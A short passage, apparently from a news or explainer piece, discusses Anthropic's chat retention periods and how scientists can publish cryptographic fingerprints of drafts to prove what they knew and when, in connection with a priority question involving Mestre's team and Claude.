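Deleting logs protects users but can destroy evidence they need. Under Anthropic's consumer terms, the company keeps chats for up to five years if the user allows training and for 30 days if not. If a scientist refuses and later suspects that Anthropic trained on the chats anyway, the company may no longer have them. Scientists can easily protect themselves by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of each draft, which doesn't reveal the text. If Mestre's team had done this, it could now release the draft and let anyone confirm when it existed. That would establish who knew about the repeats first, but not how Claude found them.
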